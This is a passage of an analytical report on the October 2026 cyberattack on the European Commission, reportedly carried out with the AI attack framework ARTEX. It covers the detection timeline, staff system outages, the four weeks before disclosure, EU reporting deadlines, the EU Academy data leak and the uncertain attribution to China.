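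Shadowserver has some evidence of how the visible installations are used, because it runs decoy computers that record attempts to attack them. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 internet addresses running AI attack frameworks sent traffic to these decoys, a small share of the thousands that were visible. This count is best treated as a minimum, because attackers who pick their targets deliberately have little reason to contact a decoy.

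The panels are also a poor guide to the attackers' nationality. Of those with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. The Hacker News pointed out that the title shows which language version someone installed, not necessarily which language they speak.

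## 22 October to 18 November 2026: detection, shutdown and internal response

The Commission detected the first signs of the attack on Thursday 22 October and said nothing publicly for four weeks. The chronology comes from dates Commission spokesperson Regnier gave journalists on 19 November and from press reports, mainly Politico's, that rely partly on an unnamed EU official. In the table, "confirmed" means Regnier said it on the record.

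| Date | Event | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 October | The Commission detects the first signs of an attack | Confirmed | Martin |
| Monday 26 October | After an initial investigation, the Commission confirms internally that it is an attack | Confirmed | Xinhua |
| After detection; exact date not public | The Commission takes several applications offline | Confirmed | Xinhua |
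| Exact dates not public | Staff have trouble with several systems for more than ten days | Reported | Martin |
| Early November | The Corporate Management Board meets urgently | Reported | The Brussels Times, citing Politico |
| Wednesday 18 November | Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen briefs the other commissioners | Reported | The Brussels Times, citing Politico |

### From the first signs to confirmation

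The attack may have begun before 22 October, when the Commission noticed it. In the March breach, the attackers held the key to the Commission's cloud account for five days before the first alerts. The Commission has not disclosed when the October attack began or how the attackers got in.

The Commission took four days, including a weekend, to confirm that the first signs came from a real attack. Some delay is normal, because staff have to rule out causes such as a technician's mistake, an authorised test or a badly tuned alarm. But four days is a long time against fast attackers. In the ConnectWise campaign, some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

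The Commission could have switched off a suspicious system on the first day, without waiting for certainty. Xinhua reported Regnier as saying that the Commission took the applications offline after detecting the attack, but gave no date for the shutdown. That date would be a better guide than 26 October to how long the attackers could work undisturbed.

### The conflicting date for CERT-EU's discovery

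*EU-Kommission bestätigt Cyberangriff* (2026), an article on the Swiss technology news site Inside IT, reported, citing Politico, that CERT-EU had discovered the attack in early November. It did not explain the gap of more than a week between that date and 22 October.

The two dates probably refer to different events. In The Brussels Times' version of the Politico report, CERT-EU identified the use of ARTEX. Investigators often notice an intrusion well before they work out which tool the intruders used, so CERT-EU could have discovered the attack first and recognised ARTEX in early November, and later accounts could have conflated the two steps. Politico also published its report before Regnier gave journalists the October dates, so it may not have had them.

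CERT-EU probably heard of the attack before November. The Commission had 24 hours to warn it of a significant incident, and even counting from 26 October, that deadline passed on the 27th. In March the Commission had informed CERT-EU one day after the first alerts. The Commission may have missed the deadline this time, or not considered the incident significant at first, but a confusion of dates is the simpler explanation.

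CERT-EU did not name a victim in the summary of its public warning about ARTEX, so the warning does not settle the question. The better date for the detection is 22 October, because Regnier gave it on the record for the institution that was attacked.

### What staff lost, and for how long

The attack mainly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems. *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (Euronews, 2026) described the targets as internal HR systems, and *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the attack primarily affected Sysper. Officials could not access Sysper for several days, according to The Brussels Times, which cited Euronews. During that time they could not use it to request leave, fill in timesheets or look up payslips.

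The attack also disrupted MyPMO, the app for medical claims. This may have affected former staff and employees of other EU institutions too. Staff who fell ill may also have lost their usual way of reporting an illness.

Translation was the only reportedly affected service unrelated to personnel. Martin and Inside IT both listed it, but neither specified whether this meant machine translation, the systems professional translators use, or something else. The EU has 24 official languages, so a long interruption could have held up policy work as well as office administration.

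Politico reported that the disruption lasted more than ten days. Paganini (2026), in *European Commission Cyberattack*, gave the same figure, while Lyon wrote ten days and The Brussels Times around ten. Most of the coverage relied on Politico, so these estimates are not independent. They are consistent with the report that Sysper was inaccessible for "several days" if Sysper was completely down for only part of the disruption.

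It is not clear which ten days these were. If the trouble started on the day of detection, it lasted into November, but it could also have started later or been intermittent. A summary attached to HuffPost Greece's article of 19 November mentions repeated malfunctions and says that the Commission was still working to restore the systems fully. This is weak evidence, since an AI tool wrote the summary and the site warns that such summaries may contain errors. However, other accounts also suggest that the restoration was incomplete. Lyon described Sysper and MyPMO as "mostly functioning again" on the same day, and Regnier said that most of the applications were back.

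The Brussels Times reported that "external services such as Outlook" kept working, so staff could still email their managers about leave or illness.

The effect on salaries is less clear. Martin listed payroll among the disrupted functions but did not report any missed payments. He may have meant the payslips and other salary information in Sysper. Pay runs through a separate system, so the Commission could probably still pay salaries while Sysper was down. A recent change, such as a new contract or the birth of a child, might have reached the pay system late.

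### Switched off or broken

Whether attackers had broken Sysper or the Commission had switched it off makes a large difference when judging the damage, although it made little difference to officials who could not open it.

Attackers can break a system by deleting its data, encrypting it so that the owner cannot read it, or flooding the system with traffic. The owner then has to repair the system or rebuild it from backups, and may lose data for good. An owner may also switch off a working system to cut off an intruder, keep others out while fixing a weakness, or preserve traces for investigators. In that case the data and software are normally still there, and the owner can choose when to turn the system back on.

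According to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026), Regnier said the Commission "temporarily took down several applications" as "a protective and preventive measure". Regnier also knew of no ransom demand. Criminals who encrypt a victim's data usually demand money to unlock it, so the absence of a known demand makes it somewhat less likely that the attackers had locked the Commission out of its systems.

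The shutdown alone does not show whether the attackers reached the applications, because an owner may switch off a system either as a precaution or after finding an intruder in it. According to Inside IT, Regnier told Politico that the attackers had targeted individual systems, but did not say which. Arghire wrote that the Commission had taken services offline "to contain the incident", which suggests a response to an attack in progress more than a precaution. The shutdown may have been both, if the Commission switched off some applications because attackers had reached them and others in case they did. The Commission has not published a list of either group.

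Even if the Commission switched off the applications itself, it could not safely turn them back on until technicians had fixed the weakness and checked that the intruders had not left themselves another way in, which may explain why the disruption lasted so long. A Commission spokesperson told Martin that it was also "preventively checking other systems". In January, by contrast, the Commission had contained the attack on its staff phone system and cleaned the system within nine hours. The October attack would have taken longer to deal with in any case because it involved several applications, but the difference suggests that it was more serious.

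### The crisis meetings

In early November, the Commission's Corporate Management Board met urgently to discuss the attack. The Brussels Times described the board as the Commission's highest internal crisis management body. It is separate from the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board.

Accounts of the Politico report differ on how often the board met. Inside IT mentioned one extraordinary meeting, while Lyon wrote of urgent meetings about "ongoing cyber incidents". The quoted words suggest that managers still considered the matter open at least ten days after the first signs. The plural "incidents" could mean more than one attack, or one attack on several systems. Lyon also reported, without giving details, that the Commission had tightened its security checks.

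The urgent meeting came at least six days after the Commission confirmed internally that it was under attack. That looks slow, but senior managers may have discussed the attack earlier without Politico learning of it. The situation may also have worsened in the meantime, or investigators may have realised only then how far the attack extended.

On 18 November, 27 days after the first signs of the attack, Virkkunen reportedly told the other commissioners, the Commission's political leaders, about it. Virkkunen is the Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, a role that includes cybersecurity. Some commissioners may already have known, especially those whose departments had lost access to their systems.

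Politico published its story the next morning. The Commission may have arranged the briefing because it knew the story was coming, as Regnier had given Politico a comment. But 18 November was a Wednesday, the day the commissioners normally meet, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The EU official told Politico that the Commission believed it had contained most of the attack but did not yet know the full extent of any damage, according to Lyon. Kitson wrote that CERT-EU's specialists were still trying to establish whether the attackers had stolen confidential staff data. A short description of Paganini's article called the theft likely, but another description said only that investigators were assessing it, which is closer to what the official told Politico.

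Many staff seem to have received no official explanation during these weeks. Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026) reports that their main union criticised senior management for letting them learn of the breach from the press. Regnier said the Commission had informed the departments concerned, and a spokesperson told Martin it had notified affected individuals. Both accounts can be true if the Commission told only the people and departments it believed were affected. In that case, other staff would have noticed that Sysper was down without knowing why.

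## 19 November 2026: public confirmation and the question of delay

Politico broke the story on the morning of Thursday 19 November in its newsletter Brussels Playbook, four weeks after the Commission noticed the first signs of the attack. By mid-morning Reuters' *EU Commission targeted in cyberattack, Politico reports* (2026) had relayed the main points, including the claim that the attack might have compromised large amounts of personal data. The Commission did not immediately answer Reuters, but Regnier had already given Politico a short statement and by early afternoon had confirmed the attack to journalists in Brussels. This was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack using an AI tool, according to ABC News' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026).

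The Commission confirmed the attack only after the press had reported it. It would probably have had to confirm it soon anyway, since four days later it warned EU Academy users that their data had leaked.

### What Regnier confirmed

Regnier confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. Regnier described the attack both as "done with AI tools" and, in a phrase that Martin quoted, as an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The second phrase suggests that the AI produced the attack itself. The first could cover anything from a person asking a chatbot for help to a framework that carried out nearly all of the attack. Regnier did not explain what the tool had done, so the first phrase is safer to rely on.

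The word "campaign" is also vague. Security specialists often use it for a series of related attacks, sometimes on many victims, but Regnier did not mention any others. Regnier told Politico, in the statement Reuters quoted, that "individual systems were targeted". Attackers can target a system without getting into it, so the statement does not show how many systems they entered, if any.

Regnier confirmed the shutdown of several applications, but he did not confirm Politico's account of which staff systems had failed and for how long. The details about payslips, timesheets and medical claims therefore come from the press, though many articles ran them alongside his on-record statements. ABC News reported that some EU digital tools were still offline that day.

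According to ABC News, Regnier said that the Commission had found no evidence of a personal data breach affecting its "staff as a whole". This would still be true if the attackers had taken the records of one department, or even of most staff. The statement also covered only Commission staff, although Sysper holds data about employees' partners and children, and other EU bodies use the system too. It did not cover EU Academy's users, most of whom work elsewhere, so the later leak did not contradict it.

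The investigation was also still under way, Euronews reported the same day. Copying a file does not damage the original, and an intruder may delete the records that would show the copying, so a lack of evidence was less reassuring at that stage than it would be once the investigation had finished.

Regnier may have used this wording simply to answer Politico, which had just raised the possibility of a very large leak. It is also unclear whether Regnier knew about the EU Academy leak at the time. But the qualification mattered, and some reports dropped it. Arghire wrote that the Commission had "no evidence of a data breach", a much broader assurance than Regnier gave.

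Regnier was also unaware of any ransom demand. This is weak evidence about the attackers' motive, because spies normally want to stay unnoticed, and thieves can sell data without contacting its owner or wait before asking for money.

### What Regnier declined to say

Because the investigation was still open, Regnier would not name the tool or the attackers, judge the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over. Martin noted that Regnier did not identify an apparent motive either.

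Spokespeople often refuse to name attackers at this stage, and a wrong accusation against a foreign state could do real harm. The refusal to say whether the attack had ended is more worrying. Xinhua reported Regnier as saying that the Commission had contained "many elements" of the campaign, which implies that it had not contained all of them. The EU official who spoke to Politico said the Commission believed it had contained most of the attack. Both accounts are consistent with intruders still being active four weeks after detection, but also with the attackers having gone while technicians checked the last systems.

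### Where the ARTEX claim comes from

The claim that the attackers used ARTEX rests on one EU official, who told Politico that CERT-EU had identified the tool. The Brussels Times mentioned the official, but Martin wrote only that, according to Politico, CERT-EU had identified ARTEX. A reader of Martin's account could easily think CERT-EU had announced this.

How much the official knew depends on where they worked. An "EU official" could be someone at CERT-EU who had read the technical analysis or someone in another department who had heard the name in a meeting. The official may also have passed on an early finding that CERT-EU later revised.

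Regnier's description of a publicly available AI tool fits ARTEX, but also other tools. Shadowserver was tracking fifteen AI attack frameworks that month. Regnier's refusal to name the tool is weak evidence for or against ARTEX, because a spokesperson who denied every wrong guess would reveal the right one by not denying it.

The timing is another reason for caution. Politico's report appeared six days after the FBI's alert made ARTEX the best-known tool of its kind, so an official who knew the analysis only vaguely would be most likely to name it. Still, the claim is probably right, because the official attributed the finding to the service best placed to make it, and CERT-EU had seen several attackers elsewhere use ARTEX in the preceding weeks. A technical account like the one CERT-EU published after the March breach could settle the question.

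### The dispute over four weeks of silence

Journalists asked Regnier why the Commission had not disclosed the attack earlier. "There was no hiding whatsoever," Regnier replied, according to Martin. Regnier argued that publicising the countermeasures could make them less effective and, as The Brussels Times reported, leave the Commission more exposed. The Commission had informed "those concerned", as was its standard practice.

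The main named critic is Cristiano Sebastiani, president of Renouveau & Démocratie (R&D), a union of EU staff. Sabah's *AB Komisyonu'nda siber saldırı skandalı büyüyor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, describes an email to staff in which Sebastiani called it unacceptable that the Commission had spoken to the public but had not sent a single message about the attack to all its employees. News organisations around the world were covering the attack at the time.

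Sebastiani also relayed a more serious complaint, that some managers had reportedly told their staff there had been no cyberattack, only a routine technical fault. If senior managers knew the truth and let that explanation circulate, it would be hard to reconcile with "no hiding whatsoever". But the story passed from staff to the union and then to the press, and the managers may have believed what they said. Before 26 October the Commission had not confirmed that it was under attack. After that, a manager whose department had received no information might have assumed that the systems were just unreliable.

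The union asked the Commission to tell all staff immediately what had happened and which data the attack had affected, and called for an independent inquiry. Current and retired employees had contacted the union with concerns, and the attack had hit personnel systems that hold sensitive data. The Commission had not responded to the criticism when Sabah published its article on 21 November.

R&D had made a similar complaint earlier in the year about the European Commission's email on the January breach. The union wrote that the IT department had sent the email only to "(some) colleagues" and had treated an extremely serious incident too lightly. It also asked whether the exposed phone numbers included private ones. A union has an interest in criticising management, but people who might receive fraudulent calls needed to know this.

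The Commission's security argument is reasonable for the first few days. Intruders who learn they have been noticed may hurry to copy data, delete traces or hide a second way in. If other systems had the same weakness, an early announcement might also have attracted new attackers before technicians could fix it. The Commission was still checking other systems in November.

Regnier's argument is weaker for the period after the Commission switched off the applications, because attackers using them would have noticed the shutdown with or without a press release. The Commission could also have announced the attack without describing its defences, as it had done within days in January and March. It did so again on 19 November, with the investigation still open and the attack possibly still going on. His argument is a much better reason for keeping the countermeasures secret than for four weeks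 of silence about the attack.

If the Commission had told only its staff, the news would almost certainly have reached journalists within hours, because the message would have gone to more than 30,000 people. The message might also have alarmed many people whose data was safe, or given them early findings that later turned out to be wrong. In March, Regnier had said early on that the stolen data was already public, which did not fit well with what CERT-EU found.

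But a short warning to watch for fraudulent messages about pay or medical claims would have helped staff protect themselves, without mentioning the countermeasures. If the attackers took personal data in October, they had four weeks to use it on people who did not know about the attack. Based on what both sides have said in public, the union's case for telling staff early is stronger than the Commission's case for waiting, though the Commission may have had a better reason that it could not disclose.

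### Deadlines for reporting to CERT-EU

Two EU laws set deadlines for reporting incidents like this one. Regulation 2023/2841, the cybersecurity law for EU institutions, covers reports to CERT-EU. Regulation 2018/1725, the institutions' counterpart to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data breaches.

The cybersecurity law applies its deadlines to "significant" incidents, meaning those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the institution's work, financial loss to it, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. The October attack very probably met this test by the time staff had been without their main personnel system for several days. It may have met it much earlier, since the harm need not have happened yet.

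Article 21 of the law then sets out a series of reports:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the institution sends CERT-EU an early warning. Where relevant, this indicates whether it suspects a malicious act or expects effects on other bodies or countries.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of how severe the incident is.
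- Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report on the cause, the effects and the countermeasures. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

The institution must also inform, within 24 hours, its counterpart authority in the country where it is located. These deadlines are upper limits, and Article 21 requires the institution to send both the early warning and the fuller notification "without undue delay".

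### Deadlines for personal data breaches

Under Regulation 2018/1725, an EU institution must notify the EDPS of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If it takes longer, it must explain why. It does not have to notify the EDPS if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can send the details in stages, so an unfinished investigation is not by itself a reason to wait.

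The threshold for telling the people affected is higher. The institution must inform them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, but the law sets no deadline in hours. Leaked bank details or medical invoices are more likely to meet that threshold than leaked names and email addresses. The institution can skip the individual messages if, for example, encryption makes the data unreadable to the thieves or later measures have removed the high risk. The law also allows institutions to adopt internal rules that restrict this duty in order to protect their network security. The Commission has not publicly said that it relied on such rules.

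### Working through the dates

The deadlines start when the institution becomes "aware". The two obvious candidates are the first signs on Thursday 22 October and the internal confirmation on Monday 26 October. The table counts the weekend and assumes that the Commission sent each report as late as permitted.

| Duty | Aware on 22 October | Aware on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning to CERT-EU (24 hours) | Friday 23 October | Tuesday 27 October |
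| Notification to CERT-EU (72 hours) | Sunday 25 October | Thursday 29 October |
| Final or progress report to CERT-EU (one month after the notification) | 25 November | 29 November |
| Notification to the EDPS (72 hours, where feasible), if the Commission already knew of a personal data breach | Sunday 25 October | Thursday 29 October |
| Message to people at high risk | No fixed date | No fixed date |

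A warning sent to CERT-EU on 26 October would have been three days late on the first reading and on time on the second. In favour of the second reading, a first sign may be a false alarm, and an institution cannot be aware of an incident before it has reason to think one has happened. In favour of the first, the early warning is meant for a stage when little is certain, and the institution need only say whether it suspects a malicious act. Waiting for full confirmation would defeat much of the warning's purpose.

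Knowing when the Commission switched off its applications would help establish when the deadlines began. If it did so before 26 October, it presumably already thought something serious was wrong, which would favour an earlier start.

The 72-hour period for notifying the EDPS may have started later still, because it begins when the institution becomes aware of a breach of personal data, not just an attack. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has issued guidance on the almost identical rule in the GDPR. The guidance considers an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. If the Commission learned only in late November that EU Academy data had leaked, its 72 hours for that leak would have started then.

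The Board's guidance also counts some temporary losses of access to personal data as breaches. Staff could not open their files in Sysper for several days, so the shutdown might have qualified even if nobody copied any data. But the Commission took applications offline deliberately to protect them, which makes it less clear that the shutdown counts. The risk to staff from a few days without payslips may also have been too small to require a notification.

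Sabah reported that the EDPS confirmed the Commission had informed it of the incident, but did not say when. The Commission had not necessarily found a personal data breach by then, since an institution can contact its supervisor as a precaution. The Commission also said it had told affected individuals. If it did so because the law required it, it had concluded before 19 November that some people were at high risk, but it may have told them voluntarily.

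### No general duty to tell the press

Neither law requires an institution to announce every cyberattack publicly. The data protection law mentions public communication only as a substitute for contacting each affected person when that would take disproportionate effort. Reports under the cybersecurity law go to CERT-EU and national authorities, which do not have to publish them. The four weeks of public silence were therefore not unlawful in themselves.

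The union has a somewhat better legal argument about staff. When a significant incident may affect users, the cybersecurity law also requires institutions, where applicable, to tell those users without undue delay about any steps they can take in response. The Commission therefore had to tell employees if they needed to change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, but this duty would probably not apply if there was nothing useful for them to do.

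No authority has publicly found that the Commission broke either law. The Commission has not published the dates of its reports to CERT-EU and the EDPS, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the deadlines. If the EDPS found an infringement, it could order the Commission to inform the people affected. It can also fine an institution that ignores such an order, but fines relating to these notification duties are limited to €25,000 per infringement and €250,000 a year.

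## From 23 November 2026: the EU Academy data leak and the search for those responsible

On 23 November, four days after confirming the attack, the Commission disclosed that the attackers had reached EU Academy, its public learning website, and that users' personal data had leaked. The same day, Euronews reported that the Commission suspected a hacking group backed by China, but the Commission has not publicly accused anyone.

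### What leaked from EU Academy

The leaked data included names and email addresses. Παναγιωτοπούλου attributed this to an anonymous EU official, but ABC News and *Euronews* (2026), a short article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, both attributed it to Commission spokesperson Regnier. It therefore probably counts as confirmed.

The list may be incomplete, since ABC News wrote that names and email addresses were "among the data taken". A learning website normally also stores passwords, usually in scrambled form, and a record of the courses each person has taken, but the press accounts of Regnier's statement mention neither.

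Regnier did not say how many people the leak affected. "The exact scale of the data leak remains under investigation as a precautionary measure," he told journalists. The Commission had still not given a number the next day, according to *China-linked hackers suspected of month-long cyberattack on European Commission* (Oren, 2026), an article on the small news site Nexus Europa.

Παναγιωτοπούλου reported that the Commission closed the site to the public on the Monday. A notice on the home page announced measures to contain the incident, including "preventive, detective and corrective controls". That phrase could describe almost any security work, so it gives little idea of what had gone wrong or when the site might reopen.

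### A notice on a closed website

The Commission told users about the leak through the same notice and did not email them individually. Regnier said it had chosen a general announcement, which also told people how to get help.

This was a weak way to reach them. Someone who took one course two years ago has little reason to visit the site, and even less once it has closed. Press coverage will have reached some of them, but probably not most. The Commission presumably still had their email addresses, since copying data does not delete it.

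The law requires individual messages only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, and the Commission may have judged that leaked names and email addresses did not meet that test. Its notice warned users against sharing personal information with anyone who contacted them about the website, and it may also have worried that a genuine email from EU Academy would look much like the fraud described there. But it could have sent every registered user a short email with no links and no request for information, even before it knew the exact scale of the leak.

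### What a list of names and addresses is good for

The main danger from leaked names and email addresses is phishing, in which a fraudster tries to obtain a password, money or access to a computer by posing as someone the recipient trusts. A thief cannot empty a bank account with these details alone. They are also less private than medical invoices, and many people publish theirs.

Someone with a list of EU Academy users knows each person's name and that they signed up for a European Commission website. A phishing email about a course certificate or an expiring account would then look plausible, and would be harder to ignore than most phishing emails, which have nothing to do with the recipient. Fraudsters can also use the leak itself as a pretext, posing as the Commission and offering help to those affected. The notice told users to watch for suspicious or unsolicited messages, which is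 sensible advice for both kinds of fraud.

The risk also depends on who the users are. Most work outside the Commission. Some are probably students or curious citizens, but a site that teaches EU policy is also likely to attract national officials and people who manage EU funds. The leak could matter more for these people than the type of data suggests, because a spy might want a way into their employers' systems and a fraudster might want to send them false invoices.

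### Whether the Commission contradicted itself

On 19 November Regnier had said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole". The statement of 23 November does not conflict with this, because it concerned a different group. The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) noted that day that nobody had yet confirmed any theft of staff data. Some Commission employees may also have EU Academy accounts, but a leak of their names would still not affect the staff as a whole.

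Readers of the trade news site SecurityWeek may still have seen a contradiction, because Arghire's article of 20 November left out the words "as a whole" and Kovacs reported the leak four days later.

It is less clear whether the Commission already knew about the leak on 19 November. If it did, Regnier's wording was accurate but left out the most important fact. The timing of the site's closure suggests that it did not. The Commission had been taking applications offline as a precaution since October, so it would have been strange to leave a public website open for four more days after learning that attackers had taken data from it. More likely, investigators found the leak, or became sure of it, between the Thursday and the Monday.

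The attackers may have stolen the data much earlier. ABC News described the incidents that the Commission first detected on 22 October as "involving its databases", without specifying which databases. If the attackers copied the user data around then, they had it for a month before any user received a warning.

### The note to staff

Also on 23 November, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Budget Commissioner Piotr Serafin sent Commission staff a note, which Politico obtained. Παναγιωτοπούλου reported that they warned of further temporary interruptions while technicians upgraded systems and strengthened their security. The two commissioners wrote that the Commission interrupted systems to protect them and their data, and that this had to remain the priority despite the inconvenience.

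Serafin is also responsible for the Commission's administration, including personnel policy, which is probably why he signed the note alongside the commissioner in charge of cybersecurity. A few days earlier, the staff union had complained that management had not sent a single message about the attack to all employees. The note partly addressed this complaint, but the parts Politico published were more about future interruptions than the union's main question, which was whose data the attackers had reached.

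The note also supports the view that the Commission had switched off at least some of the systems itself. It is more direct than Regnier's statement of 19 November because it explains interruptions in general, not only the first shutdown. However, its authors had an obvious interest in presenting every interruption as deliberate.

The attack may still have been under way more than a month after it was detected. Regnier again declined to confirm that the Commission had brought it under control and would not draw firm conclusions while the investigation continued, according to ABC News. The anonymous official quoted by Παναγιωτοπούλου said the matter was not over yet. The News International, summarising Euronews, went further and wrote that the attack was still spreading.

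That would be worse than four days earlier, when an EU official told Politico that the Commission believed it had contained most of the attack. The situation may have deteriorated, but investigators could also describe the attack as spreading if they found that intruders had been in another system, such as EU Academy, since October.

### Where the suspicion of China comes from

The claim that the Commission itself suspected a China-backed group first appeared in Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026), which Luca Bertuzzi published at midday on 23 November. According to The News International, the information came from two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Kommersant and Oren repeated the claim by the next day, but both relied on Euronews, so they do not corroborate it.

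The sources said that people inside the Commission called the suspected attackers "Panda". Oren explained that security companies often name hacking groups after animals that stand for the country they suspect. CrowdStrike, for example, uses "Panda" for groups it connects to China and adds a first word to tell them apart, as in Vapor Panda. The nickname shows that the investigators had China in mind, but it is not further evidence of China's involvement, and without a first word it does not identify a particular group.

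The News International and Kommersant gave the same two grounds for the suspicion: the sophistication of the attack and the use of ARTEX.

### Why the tool does not identify the attacker

In a blog post of 4 November, CERT-EU judged it "highly likely" that ARTEX had played a part in AI-driven activity in "its constituency", meaning the EU organisations it protects, ABC News reported. The post did not confirm an attack on the Commission. But CERT-EU published it while the Commission was dealing with an AI-assisted attack, and nine days before the FBI's alert made ARTEX widely known. The post and its timing make the anonymous official's claim that CERT-EU had identified ARTEX at the Commission considerably more credible.

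Even so, the tool is weak evidence of who used it. Its developer is Chinese, but anyone could download it, so a criminal in Europe could have used it as easily as a spy in China. Attackers might even have chosen it to shift the blame onto China. In the same blog post, CERT-EU predicted that ARTEX's public availability would "likely accelerate adoption by threat actors". Wider use would make it harder to identify an attacker from the tool.

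Oren pointed out that Microsoft and CrowdStrike had linked ARTEX to China-associated groups, including Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda. This is the best argument for treating the tool as a clue. If a large share of the people who attack organisations with ARTEX are Chinese, an unknown attacker who uses it is somewhat more likely to be Chinese, but the tool alone cannot show who carried out a particular attack. Nor would a Chinese attacker necessarily be working for the state. CrowdStrike believed that the Chinese attackers in the South Korean case were thieves working for themselves. The press used both "China-linked" and "China-backed" for the same suspicion, although only the second term alleges state support.

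The second ground, sophistication, is less useful than it used to be. Investigators have long treated a complex attack as a sign of a state, because few others could pay for the necessary experts, but an AI framework now does much of the experts' work. The two grounds therefore partly undermine each other, because the more of the attack ARTEX carried out, the less the attack's complexity shows about who was behind it.

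The sources may have meant something else by sophistication, such as the attackers' ability to stay in the network for a month while specialists tried to remove them. That would be better evidence of skill, though it could also reflect weaknesses in the Commission's defences.

Investigators can identify an attacker more reliably by looking for servers or custom programs that a known group has used before, or for mistakes like the exposed files in the South Korean case. Intelligence services may also have intercepted messages. The Commission may have evidence of this kind that the two sources did not know about or did not want to reveal. The publicly known evidence supports no more than a suspicion.

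### What the attackers seemed to want

Euronews' sources also described an internal threat assessment of the attackers' aims. According to The News International, the assessment concluded that the attackers were not targeting particular people and seemed to be testing how deeply they could compromise the Commission's network. Oren said they were not necessarily after particular databases either, and might want to map weaknesses and keep a way back in.

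This fits espionage. A state that expects to need access in a future crisis may want to explore a network long before it takes anything, and it would have no reason to demand a ransom. However, an AI framework given a very general goal, such as getting as far as possible, could leave similar traces, because it would try one system after another regardless of what they contained. Investigators might then see the same pattern whether the person behind it was a spy, a thief or someone showing off.

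The EU Academy leak does little to show who was responsible. A public learning website contains few secrets, so it would be an odd main target for a foreign intelligence service. But intruders moving through a network often copy whatever they find, and a spy could use a list of people interested in EU policy for later phishing.

### The claim of a third Chinese attack

The News International called the October attack the third China-linked cyberattack on the Commission in 2026, after the January attack on the staff phone system and the March breach of the Amazon cloud account. Oren was more cautious, writing that both earlier attacks "were considered to originate from China's cyber threat environment" but that nobody had formally attributed them to a specific group.

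The public evidence on the March breach points to the groups TeamPCP and ShinyHunters instead. The Slop's *Europe names gangs behind biggest government data breach* reported that CERT-EU had blamed TeamPCP, and described it as a cybercriminal group. The Slop is a minor site, but the rest of the evidence also points to criminals. Some of them could still live in China or sell to its government, but that would need separate evidence.

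When Barbara Bonte, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, asked about the March breach, Virkkunen warned that hostile nations were running hacking campaigns against the EU and the Commission in particular. Virkkunen named neither Russia nor China in the answer, which Eunews (2026) reported on 6 July, but Eunews thought that its reference to the geopolitical context pointed towards Russia.

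The Commission has not named a culprit for the January attack. The claim of three Chinese attacks in one year may reflect what some officials believe, but it should not be used as evidence about the October attack, because unconfirmed suspicions about two earlier attacks do not strengthen the suspicion about a third.

### The Commission's refusal and Beijing's position

According to Παναγιωτοπούλου, Regnier said on 23 November that the Commission would not hold anyone responsible before the investigation ended. This is compatible with the Euronews report, because investigators need a working suspicion to decide what to look for, and the Commission can have one without being ready to defend it in public.

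The threshold for a public accusation is high for good reason. The EU can impose sanctions on people and organisations for cyberattacks only if all its member states agree, and governments that trade heavily with China would want stronger evidence than a nickname and the use of a popular tool. A mistaken accusation would also make later, correct ones easier to dismiss.

From the Chinese side, Oren reported only Beijing's general position that the Chinese government does not sponsor or direct cyber operations against foreign governments and institutions. This standing denial does not address this particular report, and it is weak evidence either way because a government would be expected to deny such operations whether or not it had carried them out.

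### Reactions and developments up to early December

The Commission had informed the EDPS of the EU Academy leak by 23 November. The EDPS has not published any findings, which is unsurprising after less than two weeks, particularly as the Commission was still working out how many people the leak had affected.

Members of the European Parliament can demand written answers from the Commission, as Bonte did about the March breach. The Commission normally has six weeks to reply, or three for a priority question. Even a priority question sent on 19 November, the day the attack became public, would not have needed an answer until 10 December. The answer might also add little, since Virkkunen's reply about the March breach warned generally about hostile states but named no culprit.

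Παναγιωτοπούλου reported that EU bodies were checking their computer systems more intensively and using AI to help. CERT-EU had recommended this in April, so the attack seems to have sped up existing plans more than it produced new ones. The upgrades that Virkkunen and Serafin announced to staff are the most concrete known response, though the Commission has not published a list of them.

It is also unclear how many systems were working again. The Brussels Times reported on 19 November that the Commission had restored most of the affected services. Oren wrote five days later that some applications had remained unavailable during the investigation. By then the Commission had closed EU Academy as well.

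On Thursday 3 December an internal system went down and left thousands of Commission officials unable to work, according to Euronews' *EU Commission officials unable to work as internal system shuts down* (2026). The outage lasted several hours. It brought the cyberattack to mind, according to *System stundenlang nicht erreichbar* (2026) in the regional German newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung.

That resemblance does not show that the attackers caused the outage. Large organisations also lose systems to faulty updates and broken equipment, and the note of 23 November had told staff to expect interruptions. A planned upgrade is perhaps the least likely explanation, because technicians usually schedule such work for nights or weekends. An upgrade that went wrong, an urgent precautionary shutdown or an unrelated fault would each fit a Thursday morning better. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly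 confirmed that the outage was connected to the October attack, or that the attack was over.

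## November and December 2026: how much the AI tool mattered

Commission spokesperson Regnier called the October attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign". That could mean that AI helped people prepare the attack, that it carried out many of the steps under human direction, or that it acted largely alone. The public evidence best fits the second of these, mainly because the attackers reportedly used ARTEX. But nobody has published the records that would show how much of the work people did themselves.

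### Three readings of "AI-generated"

For years, attackers have used chatbots to research a target, write a convincing email or correct a program, and then carried out the attack themselves. Regnier's other description, "done with AI tools", would cover this kind of help, and so would "AI-generated" if the AI generated only some text or code.

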